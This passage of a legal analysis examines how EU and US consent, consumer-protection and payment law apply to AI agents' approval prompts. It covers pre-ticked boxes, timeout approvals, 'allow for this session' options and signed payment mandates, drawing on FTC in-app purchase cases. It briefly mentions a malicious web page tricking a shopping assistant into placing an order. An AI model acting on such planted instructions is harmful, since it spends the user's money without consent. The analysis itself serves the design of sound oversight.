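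Under *Orange România*, the effort needed to refuse also matters. If approving takes one click but refusing means opening a menu and typing a reason, consent may not be freely given, even if the user pressed the button deliberately.

Approval by timeout most clearly fails to count as consent, since recital 32 excludes silence and inactivity. Cognition's agent Devin goes ahead with a plan after thirty seconds without comments. If the plan included a use of the user's personal data that required consent, letting the timer run out would not provide it. A user who had switched the timer on would have made an active choice, though perhaps one too general to cover that use of data. If the timer was on from the start, leaving it on is also inaction, even if the user could have changed the setting.

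An agent may also handle pre-ticked boxes on its user's behalf. Tang and colleagues tested six agents on a disadvantageous preselected setting with no person watching, and four left it unchanged. If an agent left a pre-ticked cookie box unchanged in the same way, the consent would be invalid for the same reason as in *Planet49*, and the website would have even less evidence of consent because no human had seen the page.

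The legal position is less clear when the agent ticks an empty box itself. Orange's sales staff did something similar, but they worked for the company that wanted the consent, whereas a shopping assistant is supposed to act for the consumer. Rida would ask what authority the user gave the assistant. A user who told it to accept all cookies has made an active choice, but could hardly have known which companies would collect what data, so the consent may still be neither specific nor informed.

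For payments, the result can depend on who set the default. Suppose a consumer asks an independent assistant to buy running shoes for up to €100. The shoes cost €80, and the shop offers a warranty for €12.

| At the checkout | The consumer's position on the €12 |
|---|---|
| The shop preselects the warranty and the assistant leaves it | The shop relied on a default option, so the consumer is entitled to a refund |
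| The box is empty, the assistant asks, and the consumer says yes | The consumer agreed, so this rule gives no refund |
| The box is empty and the assistant ticks it without asking | The shop used no default, so the dispute is about the assistant's authority |
| The box is empty, the assistant asks, and a timer turns the consumer's silence into a yes | The same, although a default produced the purchase |

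The last row shows a gap in the refund rule. The rule applies when the trader infers consent from default options, but here the shop left the box empty and received what looked like an active choice, because the default was in the assistant's software. The consumer could still argue that the shop never obtained express consent, since setting a spending limit of €100 is not agreeing to a warranty. The shop would answer that it had no way of knowing the consumer had not agreed.

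Rida describes a partial solution in which the EU's planned digital identity wallet could carry an electronic statement that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person. The shop could check this statement and learn the limit, but it would not learn whether the consumer had chosen the limit or merely failed to change it.

The gap largely disappears when the shop runs the assistant itself. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* says businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. If a shop's own sales agent added the warranty unless the customer objected, it would be doing much the same thing as Marks Electrical's website did.

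### Extending the principle to commands and rejection letters

All these rules concern consent to the use of data or to extra charges. A developer who lets an agent delete a folder is usually consenting to neither. A recruiter who approves fifty rejections is making decisions about other people rather than consenting to anything themselves. *Planet49* therefore does not make a pre-ticked box in a coding or hiring agent unlawful, though a court could apply its reasoning by analogy.

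There is a good case for extending the rule against pre-ticked boxes to AI agents' approval prompts. The CJEU's point about evidence, that nobody can tell whether a lottery entrant noticed a ticked box, applies equally to a developer. EU legislators have also rejected consent by default in separate laws on air fares, personal data and consumer contracts, and in *ebookers.com* the CJEU used one of those laws to support its reading of another. It would also be strange if a company needed a clearer sign of agreement to set an advertising cookie than to delete somebody's database.

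A lawyer for the agent's maker would reply that the CJEU relied heavily on the wording of the cookie rule, which requires that users have "given" consent. Legislators had deliberately replaced an earlier right to refuse with that requirement. Article 14 of the AI Act contains no comparable wording for hiring agents. If the law does not require consent, a pre-ticked box cannot breach it by making consent invalid, and a regulator would struggle to justify a fine by analogy with the cookie rule.

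Consent rules can also treat refusal as the safe outcome, because a person who does nothing gets no cookie and pays no extra charge. With an AI agent, doing nothing is not always safe, as the earlier example of lapsed interview invitations showed.

More seriously, an active choice is too low a standard for oversight. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command at a prompt that required an answer. Their clicks were far better evidence that they had acted than a pre-ticked box left unchanged, but they still did not stop the command. Banning pre-ticked boxes would remove one bad design but leave most of this problem in place.

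The analogy is therefore stronger as a rule about evidence than as a rule about design. Suppose a developer sues an agent's maker over deleted files, and the maker replies that the developer had chosen "always allow". If the maker had ticked that box in advance, a judge could give the reply little weight for the reason the CJEU gave in *Planet49*. The judge would not have to find that any law prohibits the box, so the maker might still be free to ship the next version with it ticked.

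## United States cases on purchases made without fresh approval

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, and its settlements often specify what a company must show people before charging them. Several of its cases involve children who bought things in mobile games after a parent had entered a password once, or had not entered one at all. These cases are close precedents for a shopping assistant's "allow for this session" option, because one approval also covered later purchases.

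### The three-part test of unfairness

The FTC's power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone, but only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

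*Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* (2014) explained these conditions when the FTC settled with Apple. Small losses count as substantial if enough people suffer them. People can reasonably avoid an injury only if they have a "free and informed choice" to avoid it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant harm.

A pre-ticked box that was unlikely to harm anyone would be hard to challenge under the unfairness test, because that test concerns injury, whereas European consent rules concern whether a click expressed what the person wanted.

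### Apple's 15-minute window

Children's games in Apple's App Store sold virtual goods for 99 cents to $99.99. When a child tried to buy something, Apple displayed a general prompt for the password to the parent's iTunes account. Entering the password approved that purchase and also opened a 15-minute window in which the child could keep buying without limit or further action by the parent. The prompt did not mention the window, which Apple disclosed only in its terms and conditions.

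Tens of thousands of customers complained about millions of dollars in charges. According to the FTC, one parent reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game Tap Pet Hotel. Apple kept 30% of the games' revenue.

In January 2014 Apple agreed to refund all unauthorised charges by children and to pay at least $32.5 million. It also had to change its billing by the end of March to obtain "express, informed consent" before charging anyone. If a customer consented to future charges, Apple had to let them withdraw that consent at any time.

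Ramirez and Brill stressed that the FTC would let Apple keep billing for several purchases in the window after one password entry, provided it told parents what they were approving. They thought a few more words on the existing prompt would be enough. *In-App Purchases*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, lists what Apple must disclose when it asks for consent to future charges: their scope, how long the consent lasts, which apps and which account it covers, and how to revoke it. Few AI agents' approval prompts give all of this information, so the list would be a useful model for a standing approval to buy things.

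Joshua Wright, one of the four commissioners who voted, dissented. He argued that the harm affected a "miniscule percentage" of consumers, that parents who received an unexpected bill could have investigated, and that Apple already had good reasons to keep its customers happy. Ramirez and Brill replied that a company with a vast number of users may not injure many of them just because they are a small share. Some parents might discover the window from experience, but Apple still had to tell them about it before it opened. As for market pressure, customers who don't know how the charges work are unlikely to leave over them, and phone contracts at the time typically lasted two years.

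### Google's 30 minutes and Amazon's refusal to settle

When Google introduced in-app charges in 2011, it did not ask for a password, so a child could spend money by clicking on pop-up boxes in a game. In 2012 it added a box that asked for the account holder's password, but the box gave no information about the charge. Entering the password also allowed unlimited purchases for 30 minutes, which the FTC later called a ["half-hour shopping spree for kids"]. Google did not mention this 30-minute window.

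According to the FTC, Google created new confusion when it tried to fix the problem, because it asked parents to click "confirm" in a box without telling them they were confirming a charge.

Many thousands of customers complained, some of them about hundreds of dollars in charges. According to the complaint the FTC (2014) announced that September, Google employees called the problem "friendly fraud" and "family fraud". Google agreed to refund at least $19 million, to obtain express, informed consent before charging, and to let people withdraw consent to future charges. *Opening Remarks of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez* adds that Google would have to tell customers upfront about any billing window.

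Amazon refused to settle, so a judge had to decide whether its design was unfair. When Amazon's Appstore introduced in-app purchases in November 2011, they required no approval by default, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Only customers who had switched on parental controls had to enter a PIN or password. Even then, one password entry often authorised purchases for the next hour, according to Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids' In-App Purchases*. In 2012 Amazon began asking for a password for charges of $20 or more, according to Courthouse News' *Amazon Must Pay for Billing Children*. Under that rule alone, a child could spend $190 on ten $19 purchases without any prompt.

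In April 2016 Judge John Coughenour, of the federal trial court in Seattle, granted the FTC summary judgment on liability, finding the facts clear enough to decide it without a trial. Amazon had argued that nobody was injured because it gave refunds freely. The judge answered that many customers probably never knew they had bought anything, and that the time others spent seeking refunds was also an injury. Carrier Management (2016) reports that 1,573 customers asked for refunds and did not get them.

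Amazon also argued that a reasonable customer would have spotted the risk and avoided it. The judge disagreed because most people did not know about in-app purchases when Amazon introduced them, and would not expect them in an app labelled "free". Amazon displayed the words "In-App Purchasing" on the screen, but in small type and with no sign that people could click them to learn more. On benefits, the judge accepted for the sake of argument that customers like a seamless process, but found this "not incompatible" with asking for consent, according to the FTC's account of the ruling. A clear request at the start might interrupt people less than Amazon's unpredictable password prompts did.

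The judge did not order Amazon to change its design, however. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Judge Rules That Amazon Unfairly Billed Parents for Their Kids' In-App Purchases*, he saw no real danger that the violation would recur, and he asked for further arguments on how much Amazon owed. Although Amazon lost in court, it avoided the interface terms that Apple and Google accepted when they settled. A maker that corrects an approval default before a ruling might also escape an injunction, though it could still owe refunds.

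### Epic's single-button charges

Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, agreed in December 2022 to pay $245 million in refunds. According to the FTC, the game's "counterintuitive, inconsistent, and confusing button configuration" led players of all ages to buy things by pressing a single button. The company also let children make purchases without parental consent.

Saved cards made such mistakes easier. Meyer writes on a Loyola University Chicago blog that Epic charged saved cards without asking for a PIN or password. It later added a small checkbox for a "one-time payment", but still saved the card of anyone who missed the box. The National Law Review reports that Epic received more than a million complaints and concerns about unwanted charges, some from its own employees, and continued the practice for over three years.

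Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed a charge with their card company, which, the FTC points out, also cut them off from purchases they had not disputed. The order bans such lockouts. According to the law firm Venable (2022), the order also prohibits Epic from using dark patterns to charge people or charging them without their affirmative consent, and requires a way to cancel that is as simple as the way the charge began.

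Epic is the most relevant of these cases for preselected answers, because adults as well as children pressed the wrong button. An agent could create the same risk if pressing Enter refused an action in one prompt and bought something in the next. Shift+Tab in Claude Code also has two functions, but pressing it doesn't buy anything, so a shopping assistant that reused a key this way would be taking a much greater legal risk.

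### Amazon Prime and acceptance by silence

The FTC's largest case of this kind was about subscriptions. Amazon showed customers offers to join Prime, its paid membership programme, while they were buying something else. In one version, clicking an orange button marked "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery" enrolled customers even if they never completed their purchase. The only way to continue without joining was a link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery".

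The FTC sued under Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. That Act covers online sales with a "negative option feature", where the seller treats a customer's silence or failure to cancel as acceptance. The seller must clearly disclose all the important terms before it obtains billing information, get express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

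Amazon argued that the Act did not apply, because customers accepted only once, by clicking a button. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected this argument in its *Order* (2025), issued on 17 September. Customers paid by the month and could cancel at any time, so the court treated each renewal as a separate contract, which the customer accepted by doing nothing.

The court also held that Amazon had broken the Act by collecting customers' billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. Amazon argued that it got consent to *use* those details when it showed the terms, but the Act requires disclosure "before obtaining" them. A company may offer to fill in a card it already has on file, as long as it makes the offer after the disclosures.

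The court left for trial whether Amazon's disclosures were clear, whether customers had given informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple, which are the questions most relevant to approval prompts. The FTC had an internal Amazon document containing the words "customers sign up without knowing they did". Amazon had evidence that people who see a coloured button next to a "No thanks" link are likely to understand what the button does. A jury could have believed either side, so the ruling does not establish that a bright "approve" button beside a faint refusal link makes consent invalid.

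Amazon settled eight days later for a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting or denying most of the allegations. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or obstacles to cancelling had affected 35 million people. The refund money averages about $43 per person, though the settlement caps individual refunds at $51.

The design terms are in the same court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025). Amazon must:

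- give customers a clear option to decline, which cannot read "no thanks, I don't want free shipping";
- mention Prime on the button that signs people up, as in "Join Prime";
- remove a "double-stacked" sign-up button;
- show the price on the sign-up page and use "renews" or a similar word there;
- let people cancel through the same medium they used to join.

The order lasts ten years. It also requires Amazon to keep a digital copy of every distinct screen in the sign-up and cancellation process, including text that appears only when someone clicks a link or hovers over it. If the FTC adopts a new rule on subscriptions, it will replace the order's design terms for as long as it is in force. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) takes this provision as a hint that the agency may reissue its "Click-to-Cancel" rule, which a federal appeals court struck down in July 2025.

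The 2010 Act would cover a shopping assistant sold by automatically renewing subscription. It could also cover individual orders if a shop's own assistant told a customer, "I'll send this coffee every month unless you object." The Act fits an "allow for this session" permission less well, because the shopper has actively permitted later orders. The FTC could reply that Amazon's customers had also clicked a button. But an independent assistant is not the seller, and the shop receives what looks like an ordinary order rather than inferring consent from the customer's silence.

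If the Act did apply to such orders, an assistant with a saved card would struggle to comply, because it would have to disclose the important terms of each purchase before obtaining the billing details. At the start of a session, nobody knows what the later purchases will be or cost.

### The unfairness test applied to "allow for this session"

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for running shoes. It finds a pair for $80 and lets the shopper choose "allow once", "allow for this session" or "refuse". The shopper chooses "allow for this session", expecting it to cover the shoes and perhaps a change of size. The assistant then adds socks and a warranty for $30 and charges the saved card without asking again.

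A $30 loss is small, but the same loss across 50,000 shoppers would total $1.5 million. The assistant's maker might respond that only 0.5% of its 10 million sessions went wrong. Wright made a similar argument for Apple, and the majority rejected it. Offering refunds would not settle the matter either, because returning socks takes more effort than reversing an in-app charge, and the court in Amazon counted the time people spend getting their money back as part of the injury.

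But the FTC would first have to show that the charges were unauthorised. If the shopper had asked for "everything I need to start running", the socks would arguably be within the request, and disliking the assistant's choice would not make the charge unauthorised. The parents in the Apple case, by contrast, had not asked their children to shop for them.

The hardest question is whether the shopper could have avoided the loss. An adult read three options and picked one that plainly covered more than a single purchase, with "Allow once" right beside it, whereas Apple's prompt gave no hint of a second charge. But the shopper could not tell from the label when a session ends, how much the assistant may spend or which goods it may buy. On a phone, an app can stay open for days. The shopper chose freely but may not have made an informed choice, and Ramirez and Brill did not accept an explanation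 in the terms and conditions as a substitute for one at the prompt.

Whether a shopper could reasonably have avoided a later purchase also depends on who causes it. If a child picks up the phone during the session, the case is almost the same as Apple's. If a malicious web page tricks the assistant into ordering something, choosing "allow once" might have prevented the order, but few shoppers would know about that risk, and the assistant's maker should. The FTC would have a better argument there than in the socks example.

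The last part of the test concerns benefits. Session approval saves people from repeated interruptions and reduces habituation to the prompts, but it would still do both if the maker stated the session's limits. In Apple's case, the commissioners weighed only what customers gained from the missing explanation, which was almost nothing. Stating a limit such as "up to $100 in the next hour" would take one line of text.

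The FTC would find it harder to challenge a fully explained session, because it would have to show that asking again prevents enough unwanted purchases to justify the interruptions. The study by Tang and colleagues provides some evidence for this, as its participants took Operator's rare confirmation requests seriously. Purchases are rarer than shell commands and their prices are easy to read, so fresh approval probably works better for shopping than it did for the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

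| What the prompt tells the shopper | Likely position under the test |
|---|---|
| "Enter your PIN", with no mention of later orders | Close to Apple's design, and probably unfair if many people lose money |
| "Allow for this session", with no limit or end time | Uncertain; depends on what shoppers understand by it |
| The same words, already selected, so that Enter accepts | Weaker for the maker, because some people will accept by accident, as Epic's players did |
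| "Allow orders up to $100 for the next hour. You can stop this at any time." | Hard to challenge for orders within the limit |

### Where the precedents weaken

Apple, Google and Epic settled with the FTC, so no court decided whether their designs were unlawful. The FTC can issue a complaint with only a "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and a settlement binds only the company that signs it. In 2014 that company faced a penalty of up to $16,000 for each violation of a final order, but a competitor with an identical prompt owed nothing under the order. Other companies read such settlements as a guide to what the FTC will pursue, though new commissioners may have different priorities.

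The two court rulings against Amazon carry more weight, but both come from the same federal trial court, whose decisions do not bind other courts. The 2016 ruling is more useful for assessing a standing approval because it applies all three parts of the unfairness test. Its reasoning on avoidability depended partly on how new in-app purchases were in 2011. The same reasoning could apply to shopping agents today, but it will weaken as users get used to them and learn from receipts that the agents spend money.

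Apple had also received tens of thousands of complaints, and bad publicity, before the FTC acted. Ramirez and Brill wrote that they did not expect companies "to anticipate all things that might go wrong" with a complicated product. The maker of a new agent could cite that statement to defend its first release. Its defense would be weaker a year later if it had kept the same default despite many complaints.

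The injury in all these cases was financial, and courts had long accepted that charging people without permission injures them. A coding agent that deletes a customer's family photographs under an "always allow" setting doesn't charge the customer anything. The FTC could still argue that the loss is substantial, because under the Amazon ruling a "significant risk of concrete harm" also counts, but it would have no comparable line of cases on deleted files. The hiring agent is even less like these cases, because its approval prompt involves no charge to the recruiter and the rejected applicants were never the software maker's customers.

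## Payment and contract rules that prescribe a confirmation step

The FTC's settlements specify how a few companies must ask before charging customers. EU payment law sets such rules in advance for every bank, including what the customer must see when approving a payment and what makes the approval lapse. EU contract law prescribes the words on an order button. Legislators wrote these rules for people who shop and pay for themselves, so some suit an AI shopping assistant better than others.

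### An approval tied to one amount and one payee

EU law normally requires payment service providers, usually the customer's bank or card issuer, to apply strong customer authentication to electronic payments. The customer has to prove their identity with at least two of the following: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) contains the technical rules, under which each authentication produces a code that the provider may accept only once.

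For online payments, the code must also be specific to the amount and the payee. The bank must make the customer aware of both, and any change to either invalidates the code. Suppose a consumer approves a payment of €80 to a shoe shop, and an AI shopping assistant then finds the same shoes elsewhere for €75. The assistant can't use that approval at the second shop.

A customer may approve several payments as a bundle, but the code must be specific to their total and to the named payees. The regulation also requires an online account session to end after no more than five minutes of inactivity. Inactivity therefore ends the customer's permission, whereas Devin treats thirty seconds without a response as approval.

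### Exemptions that work like standing approvals

Banks may skip strong authentication in certain cases, several of which resemble an "always allow" option with limits.

| Exemption | What the customer authenticates first | What may follow without authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value online payments | An earlier payment or other action | Payments of up to €30 each, as long as previous ones since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five |
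| Recurring payments | The series, when it is set up or changed, and its first payment | Later payments of the same amount to the same payee |
| Trusted payees | The list of payees, through the customer's own bank | Payments to anyone on the list, with no fixed ceiling |
| Low-risk payments | Nothing | Payments of up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate, if a real-time check finds nothing suspicious |

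Contactless payments in shops have their own limits: €50 each, with a running total of €150 or a count of five.

The low-value exemption is the closest to "allow for this session", but it ends automatically, so the customer doesn't have to remember to end it. An assistant that buys household goods at €25 a time would need a fresh approval after four or five orders if the bank applies the €100 total. The recurring exemption suits a fixed subscription but not a weekly grocery order, because the amount varies. The trusted-payee exemption allows varying amounts, but it would not cover a switch to a cheaper shop that is not on the list.

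The low-risk exemption resembles Claude Code's auto mode in that software decides that nobody needs to confirm, but it comes with conditions that no law imposes on auto mode. The provider must keep its fraud rate at or below a reference level and have its method, model and reported fraud rates audited every year. An independent external auditor must carry out the audit in the first year and at least every three years after that. The real-time check also screens for abnormal spending and unusual device information, so an AI assistant that shops at unusual hours from a data centre may trigger a confirmation prompt.

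These exemptions are optional for the bank. Under the current Payment Services Directive, a customer whose bank did not require strong authentication bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently. The bank therefore has a financial reason to require strong authentication when in doubt.

### Payments while the customer is asleep

AI agents are not exempt from strong authentication. The law firm Ashurst explains that it is required when an agent initiates a payment for the payer or sets up a mandate that lets a merchant collect payments later. This causes little difficulty if the assistant fills a basket and the customer approves the total on a phone.

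Complying is much harder when nobody is there to check the amount. A budget of "up to €100 a month for household goods" specifies neither the payee nor the amount of any payment. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whether the bank would be authenticating the consumer or the agent's delegated authority. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers the existing requirements poorly suited to agents that make many payments on a consumer's behalf. *The three levels of agentic autonomy*, by TrueLayer, a company that sells bank payments, lists paying within a preset budget with no human present as "not yet" possible.

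Some people give the agent a prepaid card instead. According to CMS's *AI shopping agents*, this is becoming widespread among users of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. The card limits the loss to its balance but does not show that the customer agreed to any particular purchase. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, describes the remaining problem as an authorised agent that produces an unauthorised outcome.

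### What the new Payment Services Regulation would change

The EU is replacing its payment rules. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still had to vote, and the chair of its responsible committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text without amendments. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force.

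The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps strong authentication and the link to a specific amount and payee. Its main concession to standing approvals is a new Article 85a, which would apply as soon as the regulation enters into force. The article would let a bank make recurring transfers of varying amounts without fresh authentication if the payee requests them under an agreement with the payer. The agreement must state how often payments are made, their amounts, and the circumstances in which the amounts can vary, and the payer must have authenticated the arrangement with the bank.

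A consumer could use this to let one shop's assistant reorder coffee as prices change. It would not help an independent assistant that compares twenty shops, because the consumer has no such agreement with most of them.

Card payments under a merchant's mandate work similarly. If the customer sets up the mandate online with the bank's involvement, the customer has to authenticate it, but later payments need no authentication as long as the merchant initiates them without "any interaction or involvement of the payer". The article does not mention AI agents. A merchant might argue that this exemption covers an order from the customer's AI assistant, but an assistant choosing goods on the customer's instructions arguably involves the customer.

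The regulation would also require banks to give customers a dashboard of the consents to repeated payments they have given to payment initiation services, which are regulated businesses that start payments from a customer's bank account. Customers would see who holds each consent, which account and purpose it covers, and how long it lasts, and could withdraw it at any time free of charge. Banks would not be allowed to design the dashboard to manipulate customers. A card saved in a shopping assistant would not appear on the dashboard unless the assistant also worked through such a service.

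The European Banking Authority would have a year from the regulation's entry into force to draft new technical standards, so the €30 and €100 limits could change. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority has said it will consider whether agent payments need new rules, as Payment Expert (2026) reported in March. Pinsent Masons reports that the Treasury wants industry to lead on standards but is open to legislating.

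### Google's signed mandates

Payment companies are building their own forms of delegated approval. Vixio's *Agentic AI and the Next Chapter in Payments Regulation* lists Mastercard's Agent Pay, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). When Google launched AP2 in September 2025, it described the protocol as using "mandates", digital records that the user signs cryptographically so that others can check what the user approved.

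If the user is present, the assistant shows them a finished basket, and they approve it by signing a cart mandate for the exact items and price. If the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and a time. When the assistant finds something that meets the conditions, it can generate the cart mandate itself.

A cart mandate fits the European rules well, because the user approves a known amount for a known seller. An intent mandate such as "running shoes, up to €100, this week" specifies neither the seller nor the exact amount. Such a mandate is much better evidence of what the user wanted than a bare "always allow", but a signature under a private scheme does not replace the authentication the bank must carry out.

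### The words on the order button

Payment rules determine whether money may leave the account, but Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive determines whether the consumer owes it. The trader must display the main features of the product and the total price directly before the consumer orders online. The consumer must then explicitly acknowledge that the order creates an obligation to pay. If ordering involves a button, its label must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. Otherwise the consumer is not bound. This protection is broader than the refund for pre-ticked extras under Article 22, because it covers the main purchase.

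In *Fuhrmann-2* (C-249/21), decided in 2022, a man booked four double rooms at a German hotel through Booking.com by clicking a button marked "complete booking". He did not turn up, and the hotel claimed €2,240 in cancellation fees. The Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, so a clear price elsewhere on the page does not make up for a vague label. It left the German court to decide whether people necessarily associate "booking" with an obligation to pay. An approval prompt whose button reads "Allow once" or "Continue" would fail that standard if pressing it placed the order.

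*Conny* (C-400/22), decided in 2024, concerned a company that recovers excess rent for tenants. A tenant clicked a button to hire it and would owe a fee of one third of a year's rent savings only if it succeeded. The Court held that the button rule applies even when payment depends on a later condition. Because the button lacked the required label, the tenant was not bound but could still confirm the order.

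This matters for instructions such as "buy these shoes if the price falls below €70". If a shop's own assistant offers that option and the consumer's click commits them to buy, *Conny* suggests that the click needs the full label even though the price may never fall. With an independent assistant, the same click usually creates no contract with any shop, so the rule applies later, at the shop's checkout.

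At that checkout, the assistant may press the button instead of the consumer. CMS notes that the equivalent British rule binds the retailer, not the assistant's provider, and arguably makes little sense when the consumer has given the agent full discretion. CMS compares the agent to a personal assistant who shops with the employer's credit card. On that view, the agent's click counts as the consumer's, and the retailer complies by labelling the button correctly.

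The opposing argument is that the label is there to warn a person, and no person saw it. But a court would probably hesitate to hold that no such order binds the consumer, because a retailer that had followed the rule could then lose the sale, often without knowing that its customer was software. The dispute matters less for most goods, because European consumers can withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days. They can't do this for a hotel room on fixed dates, the kind of purchase at issue in *Fuhrmann-2*.

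### Correcting a mistake

The EU's E-Commerce Directive requires online sellers to give consumers an effective way to identify and correct input errors before ordering, which shops normally do with a review page. A shop's AI assistant that placed an order as soon as a customer typed a sentence would probably breach this duty, because the customer could not catch a typing error. The directive exempts contracts made entirely by email or equivalent individual messages, but it is doubtful that an automated conversation qualifies. The directive leaves the consequences of a breach largely to national law.

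Section 10 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every state has adopted, lets a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's "electronic agent" undo the transaction if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. It does not require a confirmation step. To undo the transaction, the person must notify the other side promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The parties cannot exclude this right by contract.

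If a customer types "20" instead of "2" and a shop's ordering software ships twenty pairs of shoes, the customer can undo the order under section 10. The customer would not have that right if the software had displayed "20 pairs for $1,600. Confirm?" and the customer had clicked yes. The seller may therefore leave out the prompt, but then it bears the cost of mistakes the prompt could have prevented.

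The section does not cover a mistake by the customer's own assistant. If the customer asked for two pairs and the assistant ordered twenty, the customer made no error in dealing with the shop's software. Section 14 of the same Act lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. The customer would have to rely on the general law of mistake or on a claim against the assistant's maker.

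### One pair of shoes under all the rules

Suppose a consumer in Germany asks an independent assistant for size 42 running shoes costing up to €100. The assistant finds a pair for €80 and displays its own prompt, "Allow this purchase?", with "yes" preselected. The consumer presses Enter, and the assistant goes to the shop's checkout.

| Rule | The step it concerns | Whether the assistant can take it |
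|---|---|---|
| Strong authentication | Approving €80 to this shop, unless the bank uses an exemption | It can start the payment, but the consumer has to authenticate |
| Order button | Pressing the shop's "order with obligation to pay" button | It can press the button, but whether this counts as the consumer's acknowledgement is unsettled |
| Correction of input errors | The shop's review page before the order | Yes, and it should check the size there |
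| Section 10, if the shop were American | An opportunity to correct the order | It could use the opportunity, but the section does not cover its own errors |

So the law requires two approvals, one for the payment and one for the contract, and the assistant's prompt is neither. The prompt is still useful evidence that the consumer authorised the assistant to order. But the assistant's maker can preselect "yes" on it without breaching the authentication rules, which bind the bank, or the button rule, which binds the shop. CMS still recommends that assistants show the required information and use a clearly labelled payment button, because a design that prevents the shop from complying may be an unfair commercial practice.

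If the consumer had asked for €25 socks, the bank might have applied the low-value exemption. The assistant could then have pressed the order button and paid without the consumer seeing either the shop's page or a request from the bank. A standing approval in the assistant's settings would also have removed the assistant's own prompt.

### What a drafter could borrow for Article 14

These rules settle matters that Article 14 of the AI Act leaves open for the hiring agent. They specify what the person must see, what one approval covers and when it expires. They also provide that, if an approval is faulty, the code is void or the buyer is not bound.

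A drafter could adapt the rule on batches of payments to hiring. If a recruiter approved the rejection of fifty applicants, the approval would cover only the names and reasons shown on the screen, and would lapse if the agent later changed either. Rejections sent without a valid approval would have no effect, so the applicants would remain under consideration. A regulator could check all of this from the software's records, without deciding how attentive the recruiter was.

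Such a rule would not guarantee that users are attentive, though. The Council's text cites a European Commission finding that strong authentication has been highly successful in reducing fraud. This is evidence that authentication stops impostors and altered payments, but it does not show that honest customers read what they approve.

The spending limits would be harder to adapt to coding agents. A €30 cap limits the damage from each payment, but a cap of five "rm" commands would not protect a developer, because a single command can delete a whole folder. A comparable limit would have to depend on whether the agent's action can be undone. For example, a standing approval might cover only files that have a current backup.

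## Bans on manipulative design in the EU and the UK

Bans on manipulative design bind the maker of an independent shopping assistant, even though the payment and order-button rules do not stop that maker from preselecting "yes" on its own prompt. The bans are harder to apply than a rule about the words on a button, because someone usually has to show that the design led people into a choice they would not otherwise have made.

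The EU has three bans on manipulative design in force, each with a different scope, and the UK has its own. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that goes further and would require shopping agents to ask users, at first use, which purchases they want to confirm.

### When an approval prompt is a commercial practice

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers before, during and after a transaction. It contains a list of practices that are always unfair, rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and a general clause for everything else. Under the general clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (the care people can reasonably expect of an honest business in that trade) and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it impairs the consumer's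 ability to make an informed decision so much that they make a "transactional decision" they would not have made otherwise.

An approval prompt therefore has to be a commercial practice and affect a transactional decision. A commercial practice is business conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Transactional decisions include whether to buy a product, on what terms, and whether to keep it. The CJEU interprets "transactional decision" broadly, and in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) it included the decision to enter a shop.

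The prompt "Allow this purchase?" plainly leads to a transactional decision. If a shop pays the maker of an independent assistant a commission, the maker is promoting the shop's goods, which weakens any argument that it doesn't sell them and only helps the buyer. Even without a commission, the prompt is part of how the maker supplies the assistant, which is itself a product. The pre-ticked "always allow purchases" box at set-up should count too, because it sets the terms on which the consumer makes every later purchase.

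The directive is less useful for other kinds of approval. A hobbyist who lets a coding agent delete a folder isn't buying anything, so the prompt probably falls outside it. That could change if the agent charges by use and a standing approval lets it run up a bill. Scholars writing for the DSA Observatory (2026) want the EU to widen the definition of commercial practices to cover all designs and interactions that consumers encounter online, which would make it much easier to bring the folder prompt within the law.

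### Cognitive bias and the average consumer

*Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided in November 2024, concerned an Italian bank that had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's competition authority thought customers might believe they needed the insurance to get the loan. It wanted the bank to leave seven days between signing the two contracts, and the bank refused.

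EU courts describe the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The Italian judges asked whether that person is perfectly rational or has ordinary mental limits. The CJEU kept the description but held that cognitive biases can impair such a consumer's decisions. An authority must still show that the particular practice is likely to distort the behaviour of a reasonably careful person. Offering the loan and the insurance together was not automatically aggressive or unfair.

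The judgment helps anyone who wants to challenge a preselected answer. A consumer authority can rely directly on the default effect, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention. The authority would still need evidence about the screen in question.

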